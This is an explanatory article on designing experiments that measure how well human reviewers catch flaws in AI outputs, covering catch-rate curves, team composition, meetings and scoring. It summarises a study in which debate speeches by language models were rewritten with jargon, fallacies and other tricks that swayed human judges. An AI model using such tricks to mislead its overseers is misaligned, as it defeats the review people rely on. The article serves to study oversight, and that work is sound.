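# Designing oversight experiments with teams, tools and extended time

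## Why short review studies may understate what institutions catch

Human oversight of AI means that people check what an AI system has produced before anyone relies on it. For example, a programmer might review AI-written code, or an analyst might check an AI-written report before a manager acts on it. Researchers in human–computer interaction, software engineering and AI safety run experiments to measure how well people do this. They usually give participants a set of AI outputs, some sound and some with errors the researchers already know about, and count how many errors the participants find. In most of these experiments, each participant works alone for a single session of about an hour, with few tools.

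Participants in short review studies usually miss a lot. Critics reply that no serious institution reviews important work this way, since a bank, a regulator or an AI company can put several people on a document, give them software and let them take weeks. This short-session objection holds that the experiments understate what institutions can catch. Someone who accepts it will attribute the low scores to the experimental set-up, while someone who rejects it will conclude that human review is a weak safeguard however well an institution staffs it. To test the objection, researchers need studies with teams, tools and extended time, which cost more than hour-long sessions and raise additional design problems.

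### Basic terms

Suppose researchers have 20 data analyses written by an AI system, ten of which contain one flaw each. Each analysis, with its code and data, is a *package*, meaning one AI output given for review. A *flaw* is an error that would change a competent reviewer's decision about the package. Leaving out a fifth of the patients is a flaw if the treatment effect vanishes once they are included, but a misspelt axis label is not. The researchers score every reviewer's reports against the *ground truth*, their list of the flawed packages and what is wrong with each.

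A reviewer spends an hour on each package. She correctly describes the flaw in four of the ten flawed analyses, so her *catch rate* is 40%. She also reports errors in two of the ten sound analyses, so her *false alarm rate* is 20%. Rejecting a flawed analysis for a reason unrelated to its flaw does not count as a catch. Researchers need both rates because a reviewer who objects to everything will catch many flaws without being useful.

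A *condition* is one combination of time, team and tools that researchers assign participants to. One person with one hour per package is a condition, and three people with six hours per package would be another. If the short-session objection is right, the three people should have a clearly higher catch rate, and not merely because they raise more false alarms.

### The objection as an argument

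1. In short studies, reviewers catch few of the flaws.
2. Institutions have more time, people and tools for review than the short studies allow.
3. More time, people and tools raise the catch rate for the flaws that matter.
4. Therefore the short studies understate what institutions catch.

The conclusion needs only premises 2 and 3. Premise 1 makes it important, because an underestimate would matter little if lone reviewers already caught nearly everything, and they do not. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman and Murali (2026) gave 86 Python programmers an online survey that took 45 to 60 minutes. The programmers judged whether AI-written assertions, which are one-line statements of what must be true of a function's result, were correct. They identified 49% of the incorrect assertions and wrongly rejected 26% of the correct ones. Some of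 the 49% were probably lucky guesses, because participants did not have to say what was wrong.

Premise 2 describes how organisations work. Drexler, a researcher at the University of Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI, bases a model of AI safety on it. He argues that tasks such as building a factory or developing a drug already require many skills coordinated over time, and that planning, decision-making, reporting and auditing should remain separate roles, with independent critics comparing the plans. *Response to Holden's alignment plan* describes human institutions similarly, with separate departments giving feedback and review boards investigating signs of misbehaviour. The premise is plausible, though an institution with an audit department may still spend only ten minutes on a particular report.

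Premise 3 is the one an experiment can test, because it is a claim about cause and effect. Researchers can assign some people to small conditions and others to large ones and compare the catch rates, though whether a gain would carry over to a real institution is a further question. The premise is limited to "the flaws that matter", so it is false if the additional hours turn up only slips that nobody would act on. The size of the gain also matters, since a rise from 40% to 45% would make the conclusion true without changing anyone's mind about human review.

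### Thirty-six people and a coding agent

Two studies from October 2026 are examples of the short sessions that critics complain about. One of them, *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), examined how 36 people oversaw a coding agent, an AI system that writes and changes program code on request. The participants were aged 19 to 35 and all knew at least basic Python. Each worked alone at a laptop, wearing smart glasses that tracked their gaze, and went through six short tasks in one session. In each task, the agent wrote one function and the participant decided when it was ready to hand over. Two of the functions were correct, two had a blatant defect that made the automatic checks fail, and two had a silent defect, meaning the code was wrong but passed the checks.

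Participants could reread the requirements, edit the code, run it on their own inputs and question the agent. The instructions warned them that the checks covered only basic functionality. The paper gives no total session length, but average times for the silent-defect tasks ranged from about six to ten minutes.

One task was to calculate members' balances from approved charges, refunds and cancellations. The agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. A participant who reran the supplied example might see nothing wrong, and a test with a cancelled charge would not have helped either. A test with one charge and an equal refund would have exposed the defect, because the balance should be zero.

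Participants repaired the defect in 28 of the 71 usable silent-defect cases, or 39%. In four more cases the participant saw the defect but failed to repair it, so the catch rate as defined above is nearer 45%. In 65 of the 71 cases the participant did some checking beyond the compulsory test run, so the main problem was what they checked, not laziness. In 23 of the 43 failures they did only generic checks, such as rerunning the example or asking the agent to check its own work. In six they relied on the compulsory checks alone, and in five they tested for a plausible problem that the code did not have. In these 34 failures the participant never saw the evidence that would have revealed the defect. In another five they produced that evidence but misread it. One participant told the interviewers that when the tests and the checks passed, "I assumed the solution was correct."

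The participants also did not sense that anything was wrong. They rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 after 79% of the failures, and their average confidence was nearly the same for the defects they repaired as for those they missed.

Dissanayake and colleagues acknowledge that their short Python tasks, with planted defects and a controlled agent, left out the scale and uncertainty of real software development. They ask for longer studies and for studies of naturally occurring failures in larger bodies of code. They also point out that the share of defects repaired ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on the billing task, so the overall 39% depends on which defects they chose. They report no false alarm rate.

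### Fifteen minutes with a debate

The second study concerns AI safety via debate, a proposal in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a human judge picks the winner. Its supporters hope that a false claim is harder to defend than a true one when an opponent can attack it. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) asked whether rhetorical tricks could undermine this. They had language models debate detective stories with known solutions, one side accusing the culprit and the other an innocent suspect. In most of the debates, they then rewrote one side's speeches to exploit a known weakness in human judgement. They made the speeches longer, filled them with jargon, added logical fallacies or relied on information the judge had seen early on.

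Four hundred people completed the study through Prolific, a website that recruits paid participants. The researchers analysed data from 369 of them, excluding those who failed a check on the story or read implausibly fast. Each person judged one debate, working alone from the debaters' accounts of the case. The whole session, including a questionnaire, a practice round and the debate's six speeches, was expected to take 15 minutes. Participants earned $4.50, plus 50 cents if they named the real culprit.

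The tricks moved verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2), though the sample was too small to establish an effect for any single trick. Speaking order mattered at least as much. Judges named the culprit 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second (chance is 50%). Only 30% of judges correctly identified the side using a trick, and those who did were less likely to side with it.

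This is weaker evidence for premise 1 than the coding study, because the researchers measured verdicts and did not ask anyone to find particular flaws. They also kept only the rewritten debates that swayed at least one of six AI judges, which selected for tricks that worked. The researchers acknowledge that detective stories may not resemble, say, scientific argument, that real debates may mix several tricks or use subtler ones, and that they told the models to use the tricks and so cannot say how often models would learn them in training. They do not list as limits that each judge worked alone and had 15 minutes. A critic thinking about institutions would put those first, because a panel with the source story and an afternoon could have checked each speech against the facts.

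### Evidence on premise 3

The failures in the coding study give the critic's argument some support. In most of them the participant had not looked in the right place, and more people with more hours will look in more places. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) gives a clear example, though its reviewer was an AI model. The model checked figures in a draft against company accounts and could look up only a fixed number of lines. It caught a third of the planted errors with one lookup and all of them with nine. It recognised the error whenever it looked at the right line, so its catch rate depended only on whether it looked up the right lines. Human reviewers do not always recognise an error when they look in the right place, as the five participants' cases of misread evidence show, and the paper warns that its test is not direct evidence about people.

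Pooling reports from several reviewers can also help. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to various AI models and two commercial review tools. The best single system caught 71 errors, and all the systems combined caught 93. He did not measure false alarms, which would also increase when the reports are pooled.

Who takes part in a study may also affect how much reviewers catch. Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated output despite evidence against it. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) covers nine studies that found this bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used online crowd workers on tasks in which they had no stake or knowledge. Where experts did tasks from their own jobs, the evidence of bias was much weaker or absent. This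 supports the critic's conclusion, but through expertise and motive rather than premise 3. A six-week study would not capture these effects if its participants did not care about the result.

The rival view is that more time adds confidence without adding detection, and that people in a group tend to overlook the same things. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) offers some support for the part about confidence. In one-hour sessions, twelve employees of a large technology firm judged whether an AI agent that browses the web had answered questions correctly. They could use the browser freely and had a soft limit of five minutes per question. With a new interface that listed each task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, their accuracy went from 73% to 77%, which the researchers do not regard as a meaningful change. Their confidence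 also rose, with the largest increase, from 3.6 to 4.8 on a seven-point scale, when they accepted a wrong answer. Twelve people is very few, and the researchers changed a tool and not the time allowed, but the new tool did make people more confident and hardly more accurate. Similarly, when Kaufman and Murali added explanatory comments to the assertions, the programmers took longer over them and judged no better.

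The seven errors that every one of Litvak's systems missed suggest that reviewers may share blind spots. All seven were passages he had deleted from the papers, so there was no wrong sentence to notice. Adding reviewers who also check only what is on the page would not fix that. This test doesn't establish whether human teams miss omissions in the same way, but people with the same training and checklist might well.

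Reviewers may also leave extra time unused. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment with 2,784 participants who corrected an AI system's errors less often when a correction took extra effort. In the coding study, participants repaired 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when correct work came in between. Those 11 cases come from six people, so the drop may be exaggerated. If the drop is real, a generous deadline alone will not keep reviewers alert when they go days without finding a flaw.

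Participants in the coding study spent longer on the silent defects they resolved (10.8 minutes) than on those they missed (5.8 minutes), but this doesn't show that extra time helped them catch defects. A person who spots a defect then stays to repair it, which may explain the difference. Kaufman and Murali's programmers had nothing to repair, and they also took longer when they correctly rejected an assertion (123 seconds) than when they wrongly accepted one (97 seconds). But in follow-up sessions where ten programmers thought aloud, most of those who built a counterexample did so to confirm a suspicion they already had, so some of the extra time may have come after the suspicion. The pattern also disappears when tasks are compared instead of people. Participants in the coding study caught the billing defect 75% of the time in about six minutes, and the hardest defect 8% of the time in almost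 nine.

In all of these human studies, people either chose their own pace or had the same time limit as everyone else. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) notes that research on how time pressure affects automation bias is ambiguous. Some experiments have used teams, including the replication games, which had 103. *We Ran a Research Sprint With AI* (2026), which reports on a single 100-minute session with 17 people, calls for studies across several organisations that vary the time allowed and bring the same people back for repeated sessions.

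## Deciding what a longer study should measure

To test the short-session objection, researchers have to estimate a curve of the catch rate over time for a particular team with particular tools, because a single score from a single session cannot show how the rate changes. According to *Extension of the visual search models of inspection*, researchers who study visual inspection, such as searching a product for defects, already take this approach and generally measure performance as the cumulative probability of finding the target within a given time.

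### A simple model of the curve

The simplest useful curve has two parameters:

catch(t) = c(1 − e^(−rt))

Here t is the number of hours spent on a package and e is about 2.718. The *ceiling* c is the catch rate that reviewers approach as they work longer, and the search rate r determines how quickly they approach it. In the model, these reviewers can find a share c of the flaws and will never find the rest. If r is 3, they take 20 minutes on average to find a findable flaw.

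Suppose one group of reviewers has c = 0.42 and r = 3, and another has c = 0.95 and r = 0.546. Their catch rates would develop like this:

| Time per package | Fast search, low ceiling | Slow search, high ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 33% | 23% |
| 1 hour | 40% | 40% |
| 2 hours | 42% | 63% |
| 3 hours | 42% | 77% |
| 6 hours | 42% | 91% |

A study that stops after an hour would measure 40% for both groups. By then the first group has caught nearly everything it ever will, so the critic's objection fails as far as time is concerned. The critic is right about the second group, because it has caught less than half of what it could. Recruiting more people for one-hour sessions would make the 40% more precise but wouldn't show which group the participants belong to.

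Medical statisticians have the same problem in cancer trials, where some patients relapse and others are cured. Their *cure model* has the same form as the formula above, with relapse in place of detection. *A Tutorial for Evaluating Cure Model Appropriateness* (Mudunkotuwa, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) explains that a patient who has not relapsed when a short trial ends may be cured or may relapse later, and nobody can tell which from the data. Similarly, if nobody has found a flaw after an hour, the data don't show whether someone would find it with more time.

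Trials that stop too early often overestimate the share of cured patients, according to Silva-Resende, Alvares and colleagues (2026) in *A parametric framework for assessing and estimating sufficient follow-up time*. The equivalent mistake in a review study, and the one the critics allege, is to treat flaws as unfindable because reviewers have not found them yet. Silva-Resende and colleagues also calculate how long a trial must run before its curve comes within a chosen distance of its final level. For the reviewers in the table, the time needed to come within two percentage points of the ceiling is ln(c/0.02)/r, or about one hour for the fast searchers and just over seven for the slow ones. Even a six-hour study would therefore leave some doubt about the slow searchers' ceiling.

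### Where the model can mislead

The two groups in the table differ at 30 minutes, but recording when each catch happens within a one-hour session is enough only if the true curve has the shape the model assumes. Software engineers use the same formula to predict how many faults testing will reveal. According to Pai's *A Survey of Software Reliability Models* (2002), the formula assumes that every fault is equally easy to find, that the chance of finding it stays constant over time, and that faults are found independently of one another.

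Flaws in AI outputs vary in how hard they are to find. In the coding study described earlier, some silent defects were far harder to find than others. Dissanayake and colleagues report that this difference did not show up in their pilot.

When some flaws are much harder to find than others, reviewers can appear to have reached a ceiling when they haven't. Suppose they find 40% of the flaws quickly (r = 3), another 55% very slowly (r = 0.05, or 20 hours on average) and the last 5% never. They would catch 32% in half an hour and 41% in an hour, almost the same as the fast searchers with the low ceiling. But they would reach 54% after six hours and 88% after forty. Someone who saw only the first hour would see the curve level off and wrongly conclude that the reviewers had found nearly all they could.

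The AI reviewer in *Counting the Bandages* also departed from the simple curve. It caught 32% of the planted errors with one lookup. If each further lookup had caught 32% of the remaining errors, three lookups would have caught 69%, but they caught 48%. Each setting had only 25 flawed drafts, so chance may explain part of the gap. The model also seems to have used its first lookup on the line it found most suspicious, since that lookup hit the wrong figure about twice as often as a random one would have.

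Reviewers also differ from one another. *What probability distribution describes search?* (2019) reviews research on soldiers looking for military targets in images. The two-parameter curve fits a single searcher fairly well, and the ceiling is often below 100% even with unlimited time. But in one experiment with 42 observers, the highest ceiling on images simulating an older sensor was 76% above the average observer's, and the fastest search rate was 85% above average. Averaging over people who differ this much produces a curve without the simple two-parameter shape, so an analysis should let both parameters vary between reviewers.

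The curve could have other shapes. A reviewer has to read an analysis before she can find flaws in it, which suggests a curve that starts slowly. *Evaluation of a Foundational Model and Stochastic Models* (2025), which is about forecasting failures of machine-learning services, includes an S-shaped curve that does this and a logarithmic curve that rises without a ceiling. A logarithmic curve cannot hold forever when there are only ten flaws to find, but over six hours it could fit as well as a curve with a ceiling. Researchers should therefore report the catch rates they measured at each time as their main result and treat any estimated ceiling as an extrapolation.

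Each combination of team and tools has its own c and r. A tool raises r if it runs a reviewer's usual checks faster, and raises c if it shows her something she could not otherwise have seen. The two improvements may look identical after one hour, but only a higher c changes what an institution could eventually catch.

### The example study

The *example study* is an invented experiment that uses the 20 AI-written data analyses from earlier, ten of them flawed, to compare two basic conditions. In one, a single person reviews each analysis for one hour, and in the other, a team of three reviews it for six hours. Both conditions use the same analyses and software, and each needs enough individuals or teams for a reliable comparison.

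The two conditions differ in both time and team size. If the teams do better, the result will support the objection but won't show whether the extra hours or the extra people were responsible. Separating the two effects would require more conditions, such as one person working for six hours.

Measuring the one-hour result may require separate one-hour teams, even though it would be cheaper to run only the six-hour teams and use their results from the first hour. People who know they have six hours may spend the first one reading, while people who know they have one hour will start checking almost at once.

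Improvement from practice can also be mistaken for an effect of time. In the coding study, participants repaired 28% of the silent defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after the researchers had shown them their first-round results. Participants in the example study should therefore not learn their scores until they finish all 20 analyses, and each person or team should receive the analyses in a different random order.

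### Catches and false alarms

The main outcome is the catch rate, reported with the false alarm rate. A reviewer who rejects all 20 analyses, ten of them sound, would have a catch rate of 100% if researchers counted every rejection of a flawed analysis as a catch. A careful colleague who catches four flaws and rejects two sound analyses would have a catch rate of 40%. Subtracting the false alarm rate from the catch rate ranks them more sensibly, giving the colleague 20 points and the first reviewer zero. The subtraction treats a missed flaw and a false alarm as equally bad, which few institutions would accept, so researchers should publish both rates as well.

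Requiring reviewers to say where the flaw is and why it is a flaw prevents some of this. Suppose the code drops a fifth of the patients when it merges two files. "The merge loses patients who have no second visit" counts as a catch, but "I'm not convinced by the data cleaning" does not, even though it concerns the right part of the analysis. The requirement also removes most lucky guesses.

Even under a strict rule, a team with six hours could list thirty possible problems with every analysis, and the real flaw would often be among them. Researchers can prevent this by limiting the number of reports per analysis, or by also counting the wrong reports about flawed analyses. Otherwise, the comparison could favor the three-person teams, which have more time to write long lists.

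Flaws also differ in *severity*, the damage they would do if nobody noticed them. *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams* (Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues, 2026) shows why a single total is not enough. It reports on the replication games, in which 288 researchers formed 103 teams of about three. Each team had seven hours to reproduce a published social science result, look for coding errors and propose further checks. Some teams worked without AI, some could use ChatGPT as they liked, and some had to leave nearly everything to ChatGPT.

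Brodeur and colleagues called an error major if it could affect the claims under test. Teams without AI found an average of 1.70 major and 1.00 minor errors, while teams with ChatGPT as an assistant found 0.74 major and 1.40 minor errors. The difference in major errors was statistically significant, but the difference in minor errors could easily be chance. Adding the two kinds together gives totals of 2.70 and 2.14, a gap of 0.56, which is smaller than the gap of 0.96 in major errors alone.

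Researchers should grade each flaw before the study begins, both for how serious it is and for how easy it is to see, because a subtle error can still overturn a paper's conclusion. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) planted errors, graded from subtle to blatant, in astrophysics and machine-learning papers and tested whether AI systems could find them. The strongest systems found 57% to 73% of the subtle errors, and the weakest found under 5% of even the blatant ones.

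The replication games also give critics reason for caution, because the teams missed an average of 85% of the errors the organisers already knew about. That average includes teams that had to rely on ChatGPT, and finding errors was only one of three tasks, so it is not a fair estimate of what a dedicated team could catch in a day. But it does show that three qualified people with seven hours will not necessarily catch most errors.

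### Time to first detection

For each flawed analysis, researchers should record when a reviewer or team first reports the flaw. Some teams may never find it, and leaving them out of the average time can make a worse condition look faster. Suppose five teams review the same flawed analysis in each of two conditions. In the first, three teams find the flaw, after one, two and four hours, and two never do. In the second, all five find it, after one, two, four, five and five and a half hours. The average time among successful teams is 2.3 hours in the first condition and 3.5 in the second.

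Survival analysis, which statisticians developed for data such as time until death or relapse, avoids this mistake. It treats a team that has found nothing after six hours as *censored*, meaning we know only that its detection time is longer than six hours. The results are usually graphed as a Kaplan–Meier curve, which here would show the share of teams that have found the flaw by each point in time.

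The calculation can also include teams that leave early. Suppose one of five teams finds the flaw after one hour and another after two, a third withdraws after three hours because of illness, a fourth finds the flaw after four hours, and the fifth never does. After two hours, 60% of the teams are still searching. At four hours, one of the two remaining teams succeeds, so the estimated share still searching falls by half to 30%, and the curve ends at 70% found. Counting the team that withdrew as a failure would give 60%, and leaving it out would give 75%.

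This works only if the team's departure is unrelated to its chance of finding the flaw, as when it leaves because of illness. A team that goes home after three hours because it thinks the analysis is sound has finished its review and missed the flaw, so researchers should count it as not having found the flaw in the full six hours. The distinction would have mattered in the replication games, where teams could leave once they believed they had done all they could.

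The games also show how much the method of analysis can change a result. The average time to a first major error was 111 minutes for teams without AI and 153 minutes for teams led by ChatGPT, a difference that was not statistically significant. But the 35 ChatGPT-led teams found only eight major errors, so at least 27 of them had no detection time to average. When Brodeur and colleagues compared Kaplan–Meier curves, which include the unsuccessful teams, the ChatGPT-led teams were significantly slower to find a major error.

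### Decisions, confidence and effort

A team can find a flaw and still accept the analysis. One member may notice the missing patients in the second hour, and a colleague may persuade her by the fifth that they don't matter. The team would count as successful on detection time, but an institution relying on its decision would have acted on a flawed analysis. The researchers therefore need to record each team's final decision to accept or reject the analysis separately from the flaws it reports. They should also note when a team rejects a flawed analysis for an unrelated reason, because the institution may then have escaped harm only by luck.

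Asking participants for the probability that each analysis is sound helps test the rival view that more time makes reviewers surer without making them better. If six-hour teams accept as many flawed analyses as one-hour reviewers do, but with an average confidence of 90% instead of 70%, the longer review has made matters worse, because a manager will be less likely to ask for a second opinion.

It is also worth asking people how thoroughly they checked. In the coding study, the 16 participants who caught one silent defect and missed the other rated their checking 0.93 points higher on a five-point scale for the defect they caught. Confidence was a much poorer guide to whether participants had missed something. But the thoroughness ratings were useful mainly for comparing one person's work on different tasks, since people who gave high ratings overall did not necessarily check more than others.

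Finally, researchers should divide catches by person-hours. In the example study, a lone reviewer spends 20 hours on the 20 analyses, and a team spends 360 person-hours. If the reviewer catches four flaws and the team catches nine, the team's catch rate is more than twice as high, but it catches only 0.025 flaws per person-hour, compared with the reviewer's 0.2.

Experiments on software testing have found the same conflict between the two measures. *Time Pressure in Software Engineering* (2019) describes one by Mäntylä and Itkonen in which testers under time pressure found fewer defects but more per hour. They estimated that several hurried testers working separately could find 71% more defects for the same total effort, although somebody would then have to sort out the duplicates. An institution with one critical analysis to check will care more about the catch rate, while one with thousands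 of routine reports may have to care more about catches per hour. Neither figure can replace the other in a test of the objection, which concerns what institutions can catch, however much effort it takes.

### Fixing the hypotheses and scoring rules in advance

Measuring many outcomes gives researchers many chances to find a difference that isn't there. If they test eight independent outcomes at the usual 5% level, and the conditions don't really differ on any of them, the chance of at least one significant result is about 34%. Readers could then cite whichever outcome supported their existing view of the teams.

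The usual remedy is *preregistration*, in which researchers deposit a dated plan in a public archive before they collect the data. For the example study, the plan should name the catch rate after the full allotted time as the main outcome and state what result would support the objection. The researchers might require the teams' catch rate to be at least 20 percentage points higher than the lone reviewers', with a false alarm rate no more than 10 points higher. Critics and defenders of short studies should agree on these figures beforehand, because once the results are in, each side will know which threshold suits it.

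The plan should also include the scoring rules, with sample reports that do and do not count as catches. Two people should score each report without knowing which condition it came from, and the plan should specify how they will resolve disagreements. Length may reveal which reports came from teams, so someone should first split the reports into separate claims and remove any mention of time or colleagues. Reviewers may report a flaw that is missing from the ground truth, and the plan has to specify who will decide whether it is real.

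A small pilot should come first, because it often exposes problems that nobody foresaw. Brodeur and colleagues registered their plan after a pilot event, listed their departures from the plan and labelled unplanned analyses as exploratory. Dissanayake and colleagues tried their tasks and interface on six people, changed both, and left those six people out of the results. The example study would also need to keep its pilot data separate. If researchers adjusted the scoring rules to suit the pilot teams' reports, those reports would not be a fair test of the rules.

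## Forming review teams

The longer condition in the example study uses teams of three, which can take many forms. Three statisticians who read the same pages and vote are a different safeguard from a statistician, a programmer and a doctor who divide the work and report to a manager. Researchers have to decide how many people to put on a team, what those people should know, how they divide the work, whether they search separately before they meet, who makes the final decision and what happens when they disagree. Each choice copies an arrangement in real institutions. Critics can fairly dismiss a disappointing result if the teams don't resemble any institution they have in mind.

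### Size

Team size represents the number of staff an institution will pay to review one document. A bank that requires a second employee to approve large payments uses teams of two, while a drug regulator may assign a dozen specialists to one application.

The simplest prediction of what extra people add is the pooling formula:

catch rate of the team = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If each reviewer has a 40% chance of finding a given flaw, the probability that three reviewers all miss it is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 22%, so the team has a 78% chance of catching it. This assumes that their searches are independent, meaning that one reviewer missing the flaw doesn't change the probability that the others miss it. If all three find exactly the same flaws, the team's chance is still 40%, the same as one reviewer's.

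Most teams will fall in between, even if the members never speak to each other, because some flaws are harder to find than others. Suppose each reviewer has a 70% chance of finding each of five easy flaws and a 10% chance of finding each of five hard ones. One reviewer still catches 40% on average. Three reviewers together catch 97% of the easy flaws but only 27% of the hard ones, or 62% overall.

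*The Optimal Team Size for UML Design Inspections* (Boodoo, El Emam and colleagues, 2000) describes an experiment in which the formula overestimated how many faults teams would find together. Nine teams of three graduate students looked for faults in a software requirements document. A single team found 35% of the faults on average, and all nine combined found 78%. The formula predicts 98% for independent teams, but nearly all of these teams missed some of the same faults.

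Published advice on the best size for a software review team ranges from two people to twelve. Boodoo and colleagues argue that no best size exists if the only goal is to find defects, because anyone with some chance of finding one raises the expected total. They had 16 professional designers separately inspect an 18-page software design with 19 known defects, then calculated how many defects every possible combination of designers would have found together. The typical total kept rising up to 15 people, but each added person raised it by less. The most economical size depended on the cost of finding the remaining defects later and on how long the team spent in meetings.

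### Expertise and roles

Reviewers' expertise in an experiment represents whom an institution assigns to the work, whether specialists or whoever is free that week. Expertise also affects how much a larger team helps. Boodoo and colleagues calculate that if each member has a 10% chance of finding a defect, doubling a team from two to four raises its catch rate from 19% to 34%. If each member has a 90% chance, the rate rises from 99% to 99.99%, a difference that hardly any experiment could detect. A study that recruits novices may therefore overstate how much extra reviewers would help a firm full of experts.

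The team's range of expertise also matters. Three statisticians might all accept a blood-pressure reading that a doctor would recognise as impossible. For the example study, researchers could recruit one person from each relevant field, but they would then have to draw the lone reviewers from the same fields. Otherwise, the teams might do better because they include doctors rather than because their members work together.

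Roles in an experiment stand in for departments and job descriptions. *What Makes Inspections Work?* (Porter and Votta, 1997) describes an experiment on dividing the work. In it, 48 graduate students and 21 professional developers formed 23 teams of three and inspected software requirements. Some reviewers had general instructions or a checklist. Others each followed a "scenario", a procedure for finding one class of defect, and the team divided the scenarios among its members. The scenario method found a higher share of the defects. Reviewers using scenarios did better on the defects their scenarios covered and no worse on the others. Checklists were no better than general instructions.

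In the example study, one member could check how the code handles the data, another the statistical method, and the third whether the conclusions follow from the results. The person who writes these roles should not have seen the list of ten flaws. Roles that match the flaws would give the teams an advantage that no institution has, since institutions don't know in advance what is wrong.

### Searching separately before meeting

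In some institutions, committee members send in written comments before they meet, while in others most members first open the report at the meeting. Researchers can copy either practice, but to find out whether working together helps, they also need *nominal teams*. The members of a nominal team work without conferring, and the researchers pool the members' findings afterwards.

Suppose lone reviewers catch 40% of the flaws, teams that meet catch 55%, and nominal teams of the same size catch 62%. The extra people then account for the whole improvement over lone reviewers, and discussion lowered the catch rate by seven points. Without the nominal teams, the researchers would have concluded that discussion helped and recommended meetings. The comparison is fair only if both kinds of team spend the same number of hours. If the members of a meeting team search for four hours and talk for two,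 the members of a nominal team should search for all six.

Research on software inspection has made this comparison several times. In a software inspection, people read code or design documents to find defects, usually first alone and then in a meeting. Porter and Votta describe an experiment with 21 graduate students and 27 professional developers that compared three ways of using the time. Some teams read the document to get familiar with it, then met to look for defects. Others searched for defects individually, then met to combine their lists and look for more. The rest searched individually twice and never met. The teams that never met found the most defects, and their whole advantage came from the second round, when the other teams were meeting.

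*Does Every Inspection Really Need a Meeting?* (Johnson and Tjahjono, 1998) compared reviews with and without meetings in 24 groups of three. Reviews with meetings took significantly more effort and did not find significantly more defects, but they were significantly better at removing false alarms, and participants preferred them. The thesis *Software group reviews and the impact of procedural roles* reports a similar result from two experiments on reviewing COBOL code. Groups that met found more defects than the average individual but no more than nominal groups, in which individuals' findings are pooled without a meeting. Meeting also filtered out some of the individuals' false alarms.

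These experiments give little reason to expect people to find more flaws by meeting than by continuing to search. Boodoo and colleagues list likely reasons from research on groups that generate ideas. Only one person can speak at a time, members keep quiet for fear of criticism, and some leave the work to others.

The advantage on false alarms matters for the example study. If three independent reviewers each have a false alarm rate of 20%, 49% of the sound analyses will receive an objection from at least one of them. A nominal team should therefore have a way to discard bad reports, such as an outside reviewer who spends an hour sorting the pooled list. Without this step, the researchers would be comparing a raw list with one already filtered in a meeting. The time spent sorting counts towards the team's total hours.

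Each member of a team that meets should also hand in a private list of flaws before the meeting. Researchers can then compare these lists with the team's final report to see which flaws the team first found in the meeting and which it dropped there. The private lists cannot fully replace separate nominal teams, because people who expect a meeting may prepare differently. Boodoo and colleagues mention one study in which inspectors prepared more thoroughly when a meeting was to follow.

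### Decisions and disagreement

Someone eventually has to accept or reject the package. In one institution any department can block a report, in another a committee votes, and in a third a manager listens to everyone and decides alone. The rule can matter as much as the size of the team. For three independent reviewers with the catch and false alarm rates used above, the results would be:

| Rule | Catch rate | False alarm rate |
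|---|---|---|
| One reviewer decides | 40% | 20% |
| Any one of three can reject | 78% | 49% |
| Two of three must object | 35% | 10% |

Under majority rule, the team catches fewer flaws than one person working alone. But this calculation assumes that people vote only on what they found themselves. In a real meeting, a member who notices that a fifth of the patients are missing can show her colleagues the line of code responsible. Confirming a flaw is usually much easier than finding it, so a team that listens to such members could catch nearly 78% of flaws and still reject most false alarms. If her colleagues talk her out of it, the team may do worse than she would have alone. Researchers should report how often a team adopts a correct finding that only one member made, since this largely determines whether the meeting is worth having.

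Researchers also have to decide what an outvoted team member can do. She could send the disputed claim and her evidence to a referee, much as a bank employee might take a concern to the head of risk. The referee should know the field but not have seen the ground truth or know which condition the claim came from. Lone reviewers should be able to consult the same referee, and everyone needs a limit on referrals, or teams will refer all their doubts. Researchers should record the decision before and after the referee's ruling, because a skilled referee could otherwise make a poor team look good.

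### The Lucent experiment

Lucent Technologies, an American maker of telephone equipment, let researchers randomly vary its review teams on a live commercial project. *An Experiment to Assess the Cost-Benefits of Code Inspections* (Porter, Siy and colleagues, 1997) reports the results of 88 inspections from June 1994 to December 1995. The project was a compiler, a program that translates code into another form, for developers working on the company's telephone switches. It contained over 55,000 new lines of C++. The reviewers came from a pool of 11 experienced developers, six of whom were writing the compiler. A few others helped at busy times.

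Siy joined the project to run the experiment. Whenever an author finished a unit of code, about 300 lines on average, Siy randomly chose the reviewers and the type of inspection. Inspections varied in the number of reviewers on a team (one, two or four, not counting the author), the number of teams (one or two) and, where there were two teams, whether the author had to repair the defects the first team found before the second team began. The researchers left out two teams of four because they were too expensive.

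| Reviewers per team | One team | Two teams, repair in between | Two teams, no repair in between |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 5 | 18 |
| 2 | 26 | 4 | 15 |
| 4 | 13 | – | – |

The table shows the number of inspections. Each reviewer first searched alone, with no checklist or special role, and usually kept to the company's limit of two hours for 300 lines. The reviewers then met with the author, and one of them paraphrased the code aloud while the others raised problems. Siy attended 125 of the 130 meetings to check the records.

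Before the experiment, the researchers ran simulations to estimate how many inspections they would need. They simulated units of code with varying numbers of defects and two inspection methods, each with its own probability of finding a defect. They then tested the results for statistical significance, repeating the process 100 times for each of 600 combinations of assumptions. They concluded that five inspections per condition would be enough to detect a difference of 7.5 percentage points in the share of defects found.

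That was optimistic. The researchers counted a difference as detectable if more than half of the simulated experiments found it at the 10% significance level, whereas researchers today usually want an 80% chance at the 5% level. The invented code contained an average of 53 to 107 defects per thousand lines, but the real inspections found a median of 12. Either the reviewers missed most of the defects or the code had far fewer than the researchers assumed. If it had fewer, chance played a larger part in the results, and the experiment could have detected only larger differences.

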